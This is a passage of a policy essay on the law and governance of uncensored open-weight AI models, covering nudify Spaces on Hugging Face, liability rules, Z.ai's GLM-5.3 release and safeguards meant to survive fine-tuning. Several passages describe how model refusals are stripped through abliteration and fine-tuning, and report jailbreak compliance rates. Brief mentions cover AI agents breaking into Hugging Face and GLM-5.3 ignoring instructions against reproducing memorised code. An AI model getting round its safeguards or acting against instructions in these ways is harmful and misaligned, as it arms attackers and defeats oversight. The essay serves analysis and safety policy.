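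Britain's Online Safety Act covers sites where users can see what other users upload, which would include a model hub. These sites must assess the risk of illegal content, including terrorist material, and take it down quickly once they know about it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Here too, the duty to remove material applies only if it is illegal.

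| What somebody reports to a hub | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake nude picture of a real person | Remove it within 48 hours if that person asks | Remove it, under most national laws | Remove it |
| A working tool that undresses people in photographs | No removal duty | Probably disable it, since December 2026 | Depends on a planned ban |
| A page that offers a model for use in a chemical attack | No removal duty, but staff who knowingly help risk prosecution | Remove the page and tell the police | Remove the page |
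| An altered general model that answers weapons questions | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### Undressing tools at Hugging Face

Complaints about sexual deepfakes have had more effect, because the content is clearly illegal in many countries. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) is the full report on the AI Forensics tests, in which popular image-editing Spaces undressed the woman in a picture. A Space falls between storage and a hosted service, because a user writes the tool and Hugging Face supplies the computer it runs on.

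The researchers collected up to 100 of the most popular Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Makers had included a check on the output in 3 per cent of these Spaces, and none of the Spaces checked the request or the uploaded picture. The 3 per cent counts only checks that makers added, though The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* treats it as the rate at which Hugging Face enforces its own policy.

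Bouchaud and Semenzin also published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. They used a model to classify the requests and checked a sample. The model classed 73 per cent as sexual. Of these, 83 per cent asked the Space to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7 per cent, or about 53 requests, concerned a minor.

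They call the 73 per cent a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use, but that is doubtful. They did not record accounts, so someone who got the error message and reworded the request five times would count five times. Mainstream chatbots also refuse such requests, which probably drives the people who make them to Spaces. The experiment does show that many requests were for images that would be illegal to share in much of Europe.

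Officials reacted within days. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported on 30 July that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for childhood, was referring the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and the police reporting service Pharos. The same day, US Senator Maggie Hassan sent Hugging Face a letter, published by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), asking how many such tools it had removed and how it divided responsibility for preventing misuse among itself, the maker of a Space and the developer of the model. She gave it until 20 August to reply.

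Hassan also asked about a reported statement by Hugging Face that it could not technically filter requests or scan results across the whole site. A week later, the AI Forensics web page for *Unmoderated by Design* described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. This would let the company find the tools without reading anyone's requests, though it would not scan every result. A hub could test text models in a similar way, but a model that failed a test on weapons questions would still not be illegal.

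Neither step compelled Hugging Face to act. A letter from a single senator is not an order, and according to Loupia, the French offence applies to whoever distributes a fake image, who may be someone other than the host.

The EU ban that began to apply on 2 December 2026 is stronger. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces its wording, which covers placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that makes such images without the person's explicit consent. The law firm Paul, Weiss reads it as also covering general image generators whose providers fail to add reasonable safeguards. A Space is a working system, so its maker may well be breaking the law. It is less clear whether Hugging Face "puts into service" a tool that somebody else wrote but that runs on Hugging Face's machines. If the Space is illegal, a notice about it should now oblige Hugging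 Face to act, though a notice about an altered text model still would not.

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that, on the ban's first day, officials used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about such apps. The announcement does not mention Hugging Face. The Commission directly supervises services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Hugging Face does not appear to be one of them. National regulators oversee the rest. CNA's *France opens probe into creator platform Mym over suspected rule breaches* reports that Arcom, which oversees platforms established in France, in October gave another site 15 days to answer its questions.

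Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers began slowly. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that users in Germany and Italy could still reach nine of the ten most visited undressing sites on the morning the ban took effect. At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which cites Politico, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies in September that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images.

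The Next Web also gives the counterargument that a repository is not an undressing service, and that the case for holding it responsible for its users would apply equally to GitHub or any cloud provider. This is persuasive for stored files but less so for Spaces, where undressing apps run on Hugging Face's machines and the company can switch them off.

### Companies that sell a model's answers

Section 230 protects a company only from liability for information that "another" provider supplied. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, a law journal article, points out that the statute counts as a provider anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company that runs a model and sells its answers looks like the provider of those answers. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told Fortune (2025) that courts readily protect AI that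 quotes other people's pages, as a search engine does, but that Congress did not design the law for what platforms generate themselves. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, also thinks it does not protect the companies behind chatbots, according to the magazine Reason.

This issue is not settled. The user who asks a question does not write the answer, the developer who builds the model does not choose it, and the model is not a legal person. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) still described the issue as a battleground in May.

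An uncensored service has a weaker claim to immunity under Section 230 than an ordinary chatbot. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses this immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site had required people looking for a room to state their sex and sexual orientation. Abliteration.ai removed a model's refusals so that it would answer, so if an answer helped an attacker, the company would have made the change that allowed it.

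The company might also struggle to shift liability to the model's developer. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told GZERO Media that liability generally falls on whoever deploys a model. The deployer may have a claim against the developer, but much depends on how the deployer changed the model. Z.ai could argue that its own version of GLM-5.3 would have refused more often.

Product liability, the law on defective goods, may be the victims' best route. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the maker of a companion chatbot over her son's death, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. In a design claim, the victim usually has to show that the maker could have chosen a reasonable safer design. This is a problem for an uncensored service, because the original model is a safer design that existed before the company altered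 it. The company could answer that its customers want fiction or hacking help that the original declines to give, but a model that kept only its weapons refusals would have served them too, if the company could make one. The victims would also have to prove that the model's advice made a difference, and the defence would cite the laboratory trial in which most beginners failed with or without AI.

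Consumer protection law fits less well. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so it could act against Abliteration.ai if the company promised that its models would not write about self-harm and they did. But truthfully advertising a model that never refuses is not deceptive. The Commission can also act against unfair practices, but the victims of a chemical attack would not be the company's customers, so the Commission would have to stretch the idea of consumer injury to include them.

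British criminal law is stricter in one respect, because section 54 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to provide instruction in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, including instruction made available to the public at large. The accused has a defence if their purpose had nothing to do with terrorism, and a company would argue that its purpose was to sell subscriptions. No court seems to have decided whether a company provides instruction when its model gives a user instructions. The Online Safety Act adds little, because it has generally not covered chatbots that one person uses alone, although the government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

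No general law in the United States requires companies to check who is buying access to an uncensored model. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it does not appear to have finished the rule. If a hosted service required a passport, its users could no longer assume that their questions were anonymous.

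The law currently gives services a reason to know as little as possible about their customers. It is an offence to supply weapons information to a person known to be planning an attack, but a service that keeps no conversations will rarely know of such plans. Venice.ai advertises that it does not store its customers' conversations. Many people choose it for that privacy, which a duty to verify customers and look for signs of an attack would reduce. Fewer customers would be affected if the duty applied only to altered versions of the most capable models.

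### Do the new frontier-AI laws apply?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Those risks include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, and Illinois's SB 315 appears to be too.

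SB 53 applies to a developer that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The fine-tuning in the earlier example took about 4.8 × 10¹⁷.

10²⁶ ÷ (4.8 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 2 × 10⁸

The hobbyist would have to use about 200 million times as much computing for the law to apply. Someone who alters a model that was above the threshold is not covered either, because the threshold applies to the computing that person used. Many well-known open-weight models are below the threshold anyway. Meta reports that training the largest Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so Nous Research's Hermes 4, which is derived from it, would not be covered. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

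None of these laws appears to give a hub duties for storing somebody else's model, and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would not change that. Nvidia trains its own open-weight models and has far more than enough revenue to qualify, so it could have duties as a developer if one of its models passed the threshold. Those duties would not extend to the thousands of altered copies on the hub.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models also work mainly through the companies that train them. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mostly on technical discussions with these companies and expects to use its formal powers when voluntary compliance fails.

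## Can pressure on the original developers do the work instead?

The new frontier-AI laws work mainly through the companies that train models, and there are far fewer of those than there are producers. In the 10a Labs data, the shares of uncensored repositories descended from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen add up to:

0.57 × 0.5 + 0.38 × 0.8 ≈ 0.59

So models from two companies gave rise to nearly three-fifths of the uncensored repositories.

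Small numbers matter because it takes only one defector to put a dangerous model into circulation. Suppose, as an invented example, that everybody who could publish such a model independently has a 99 per cent chance of deciding not to. The chance that all of them hold back is

10 developers: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

1,055 producers: 0.99¹⁰⁵⁵ ≈ 0.00002

Real developers watch each other instead of deciding independently, which can strengthen restraint or destroy it. But a norm could plausibly hold among ten companies in a way it could not among a thousand hobbyists. A developer also decides before anyone else has the file, when a single choice still affects every later copy.

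### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back its weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that selected partners would get access first, and that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. They also reported that Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work.

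Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying a release of weights. OpenAI had done so in July 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed gpt-oss for more tests and pointed out that nobody can pull weights back. Tannenwald tests for a taboo by asking who has to justify themselves. The result here differs from the one for GPT-4chan, because Z.ai explained its precautions before anyone had criticised it.

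The announcement also promoted the model. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding flaws, against 83.8 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations may use. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it trailed Mythos 5, 54.4 to 78.0. Nobody had independently verified these figures when Z.ai published them. Calling a model dangerous also tells customers that it is powerful, so the delay is weaker evidence of conviction than it looks.

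According to noze, Z.ai then released the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline. After that, its promise to reserve sensitive functions for verified users could apply only to its own service. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, calls these guardrails temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. Within days of the release, several developers had published altered versions.

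Checks before release can't show everything a model could do with further training. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's model card attributes every gain to further training, adding that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The score for turning flaws into attacks rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. Somebody else with the weights and a large budget could also train the model further after release.

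### The critics and their interests

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking, about four months behind the best American models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anyone could download GLM-5.3, while some of those American models were open only to vetted users.

Anthropic criticised Z.ai on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that the company had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". The official version refused a plainly malicious request, but after simple changes to how the researchers presented the request, it complied in 64 or 92 per cent of attempts, depending on the change. An altered copy complied every time. On two of three broader sets of harmful requests,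 alteration cut the refusal rate from above 90 per cent to about 3 and 2 per cent, while the model kept most of its general ability.

GLM-5.3 refused more than nine in ten of those requests before anyone altered it, so "without meaningful safeguards" is a harsh description. It is fair if a safeguard counts only when it withstands a determined user, but almost every open-weight model fails that standard, including gpt-oss, whose refusals OpenAI's own team trained away almost completely. GLM-5.3 differed from the others mostly in how much it could do once its refusals were gone.

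Neither Anthropic nor CAISI is a neutral judge. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and publishes no weights of its own, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that it is planning to sell shares to the public. CAISI is part of the US government, a rival of China's. However, the result of a third test, reported in Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), agrees with theirs. Irregular, a security company, ran the official version of the model through 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none and completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

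In August there was still some reason to think the alarm was exaggerated. The DeepLearning.AI article cited a July test in which Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, achieved the most severe kind of attack on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. GLM-5.3 weakened that argument within weeks. When Anthropic ran the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose abilities had led Anthropic to restrict access in the spring.

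Kumari's account contains no reply from Z.ai to these criticisms, but when the company announced the model, it argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not just to organisations that closed providers select. It also promised to audit some open-source projects itself. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit, and Hugging Face had used the previous GLM model to investigate the attack on its own systems.

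All of this concerned hacking, and a delay is worth more there than it would be for weapons. Before models as capable as Mythos Preview spread, defenders with access to it found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, which the owners could then begin to fix. Against a lag of about four months between closed and open models, two extra weeks add roughly an eighth:

14 days ÷ 120 days ≈ 0.12

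There is no equivalent of a software security update for a pathogen. New vaccines take months at best, and stocks of protective equipment take years to build. A two-week delay therefore helps against weapons of mass destruction mainly if the developer uses it for tests that could lead it not to publish at all.

### Safeguards built to survive alteration

Researchers have tried to train refusals that fine-tuning cannot remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) trained models against simulated attackers and reported that the safeguards held through hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step slightly adjusts the weights. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the attack, sometimes as minor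 as a different random ordering of the data, could defeat protections that had looked strong. A hobbyist who tries twenty settings overnight may therefore remove a safeguard that withstood every attack its developers thought of.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is more promising than training it to withhold that knowledge. A separate Irregular test of finding flaws in open-source code illustrates how firmly models retain what they have learned. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, and GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced such code even when the instructions forbade it.

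*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the main experiment on leaving dangerous knowledge out of training data. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and other institutions trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with texts about biological threats filtered out. A keyword filter flagged documents, which a trained classifier then assessed. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

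O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. The filtered models did little better than guessing, with no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. The team then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on biothreat texts for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and the filtered models still resisted substantially. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had seldom lasted more than a few dozen steps, and the team reports a more than tenfold improvement.

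An attack of that size is large for a hobbyist but small beside the original training, which used about half a trillion fragments:

300 million ÷ 500 billion = 0.0006

A state or a rich company could do much more. Somebody working alone would first have to collect millions of pages of relevant and accurate text, which itself requires knowing the field.

The experiment's most important limit is that the filtered models could still use relevant information when O'Brien and colleagues gave them passages containing it or a search tool. Filtering therefore removes knowledge from a model but leaves much of its ability to explain, which is what the tutor argument is about. The user still has to find the right documents and recognise that they are right. A complete beginner might fail at that, but a scientist working outside their own field, who would probably benefit most from a tutor, might not.

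The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small, and larger ones may be able to work out some of what is missing from neighbouring science. Results from bigger developers are mixed. OpenAI's filtering of the gpt-oss data failed in the test that Casper and colleagues cite. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic lowered a model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would score 25:

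(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance. This is a real reduction, but far from ignorance.

A newer study, *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), is more encouraging about scale. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Filtering fragments of text instead of whole documents did less damage to what they wanted to keep. Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models, and their largest filtered model was as weak at medicine as one trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. However, medicine is a broad and well-marked subject, whereas weapons knowledge is scattered through ordinary biology and chemistry.

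Because of that scattering, filtering can also harm legitimate science. *Deep Ignorance* found no loss in unrelated abilities, but virologists and vaccine developers need the related ones. A wide filter would make an open model less useful to them, and someone running it in a hospital laboratory could not apply for an exemption. Developers could offer the missing knowledge to verified scientists through a hosted service, as SecureBio's researchers propose for refusals, but those scientists would lose the privacy that made them choose open weights.

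Data filtering would have done much less to limit GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Z.ai rewarded the model for finding software flaws, but it became better at exploiting them than the company intended. Hacking is hard to separate from programming, and people want such a model mostly for programming. They can more easily do without advice on enhancing a pathogen. That is a reason to expect a developer norm on weapons to achieve more than the GLM-5.3 episode suggests.

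### What a developer can do before publishing

| Step | Who has taken it | What it could do about weapons | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a copy whose refusals are gone | OpenAI, for gpt-oss | Shows roughly what later uncensored copies could do | Others may train the model further than the testers did |
| Filter weapons knowledge out of the training data | OpenAI, in part; researchers, on small models | Leaves an uncensored copy with less to reveal | Users can supply the missing texts |
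| Release in stages | OpenAI, with GPT-2; Z.ai, briefly, with GLM-5.3 | Makes time for tests | Usually ends with the same file in public |
| Withhold the weights | Anthropic, for its Claude models; OpenAI, for its strongest | Keeps refusals and filters in the company's hands | Users lose the benefits of open weights, and a rival may publish something similar |

The first step takes the fewest resources. As with gpt-oss, it shows what a model can do, not just whether it refuses. CAISI and AISI already do this with closed models. In their joint test, which included Kimi K3, they switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' underlying capabilities. They ran the test before Kimi K3's weights were released, so governments can get results before a release, at least when the developer lets people use the model first.

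Z.ai had a similar opportunity in August. Anthropic's researchers made an altered version of GLM-5.3 after the release and published what it could do. Z.ai could have made such a version itself during its two weeks, and decided what test result would stop it from releasing the model.

Releasing in stages goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI published only the smallest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It published larger versions over the following months and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had already trained and released their own copy of the full-sized model. The delay allowed time for research and debate, but it could not have kept such a model from the public for long because others were able to build one.

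Publishing only a smaller version of a model is a compromise between staging and withholding, but a smaller model is not always safe. A researcher at Anthropic gave GLM-5.3's Flash version, which has fewer than half the parameters of the full model, public information about two known software flaws. The model combined them into a working attack in eight hours for $20.40, and the researcher spent 20 minutes on the task.

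### Who has promised what

The broadest promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below them. The signatories included the open-weight developers Meta, Mistral AI and Zhipu (Z.ai). In 2025, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind, and Zhipu was not among them.

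Meta published its policy in February 2025. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of the catastrophes the policy lists, such as a chemical or biological attack, Meta says it will not release the model until it has reduced the risk. This applies to both open and closed releases, but Meta itself judges whether a model has reached the threshold.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed a separate set of safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance. They promised to have safety teams and to run adversarial tests before releasing models. The commitments do not prohibit publishing weights, and several signatories have built their reputations abroad by doing so.

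The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models has more force, because companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks developers of the largest models to test them as skillfully as a realistic misuser could, which for open-weight models ought to include removing the refusals. Mistral AI signed the code, but Meta refused, and no large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

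Nobody outside these companies can yet impose much of a penalty for breaking most of these promises, so the main pressure is on their reputations. That pressure has a mixed effect on Z.ai. Reuters described the company as gaining traction among Western developers, so it would lose customers in a scandal. But the US government had already put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, in January 2025, so the threat of listing no longer gives Washington much leverage. Pressure from Beijing would probably count for more. China has joined the treaties against biological and chemical weapons and has no more interest than the United States in arming a terrorist, so a norm limited to weapons has a better chance there than American complaints about hacking.

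### The American argument over open weights

Until 2026 American policy mostly favoured open release. The NTIA report of July 2024 recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, but collect evidence and be ready to act. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it was dropping the rule. Its *America's AI Action Plan* two months later called for federal support for open models and let developers decide whether to publish.

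The launch of GLM-5.3 reopened this question. On 17 August, weeks after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the model's launch page and warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours caution, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia wants the United States to publish more open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). Each is also arguing for his company's interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones.

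Anthropic has proposed something more limited than a ban. It wants governments to independently test sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors, and developers to put safeguards around dangerous hacking abilities. But if only the United States restricted its developers, GLM, Kimi and Qwen would remain available to download, and American researchers would depend even more on Chinese models. Stopping the supply would require international restrictions, which could hardly work without China.

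Supporters of open release have a serious argument that doesn't depend on denying the danger. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, told Newsroom America that the clearest reason for openness is to prevent a mass concentration of power, which is close to Weidmann's argument. AISI calls the risk of misuse from open models "persistent and irreversible", but it also lists real benefits, including privacy, lower cost and a foundation that no provider can change or switch off, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

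A developer norm confined to weapons would leave nearly all of that intact. A model that never learned much about enhancing pathogens can still run privately, audit software for a small security team and compete with the largest companies' models. Filtering the training data does give the developer a little extra power, because the developer decides what to remove, but publishing the criteria would let outsiders check that the filter removes weapons knowledge and not political content.

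The hard case is a model that still gives serious help with a weapon after the developer has filtered its training data and tested it with its refusals removed. The developer must then either withhold the weights or publish them, knowing it can't take them back. A company that withheld them would give up a launch and perhaps lose its lead to a rival that might publish anyway.
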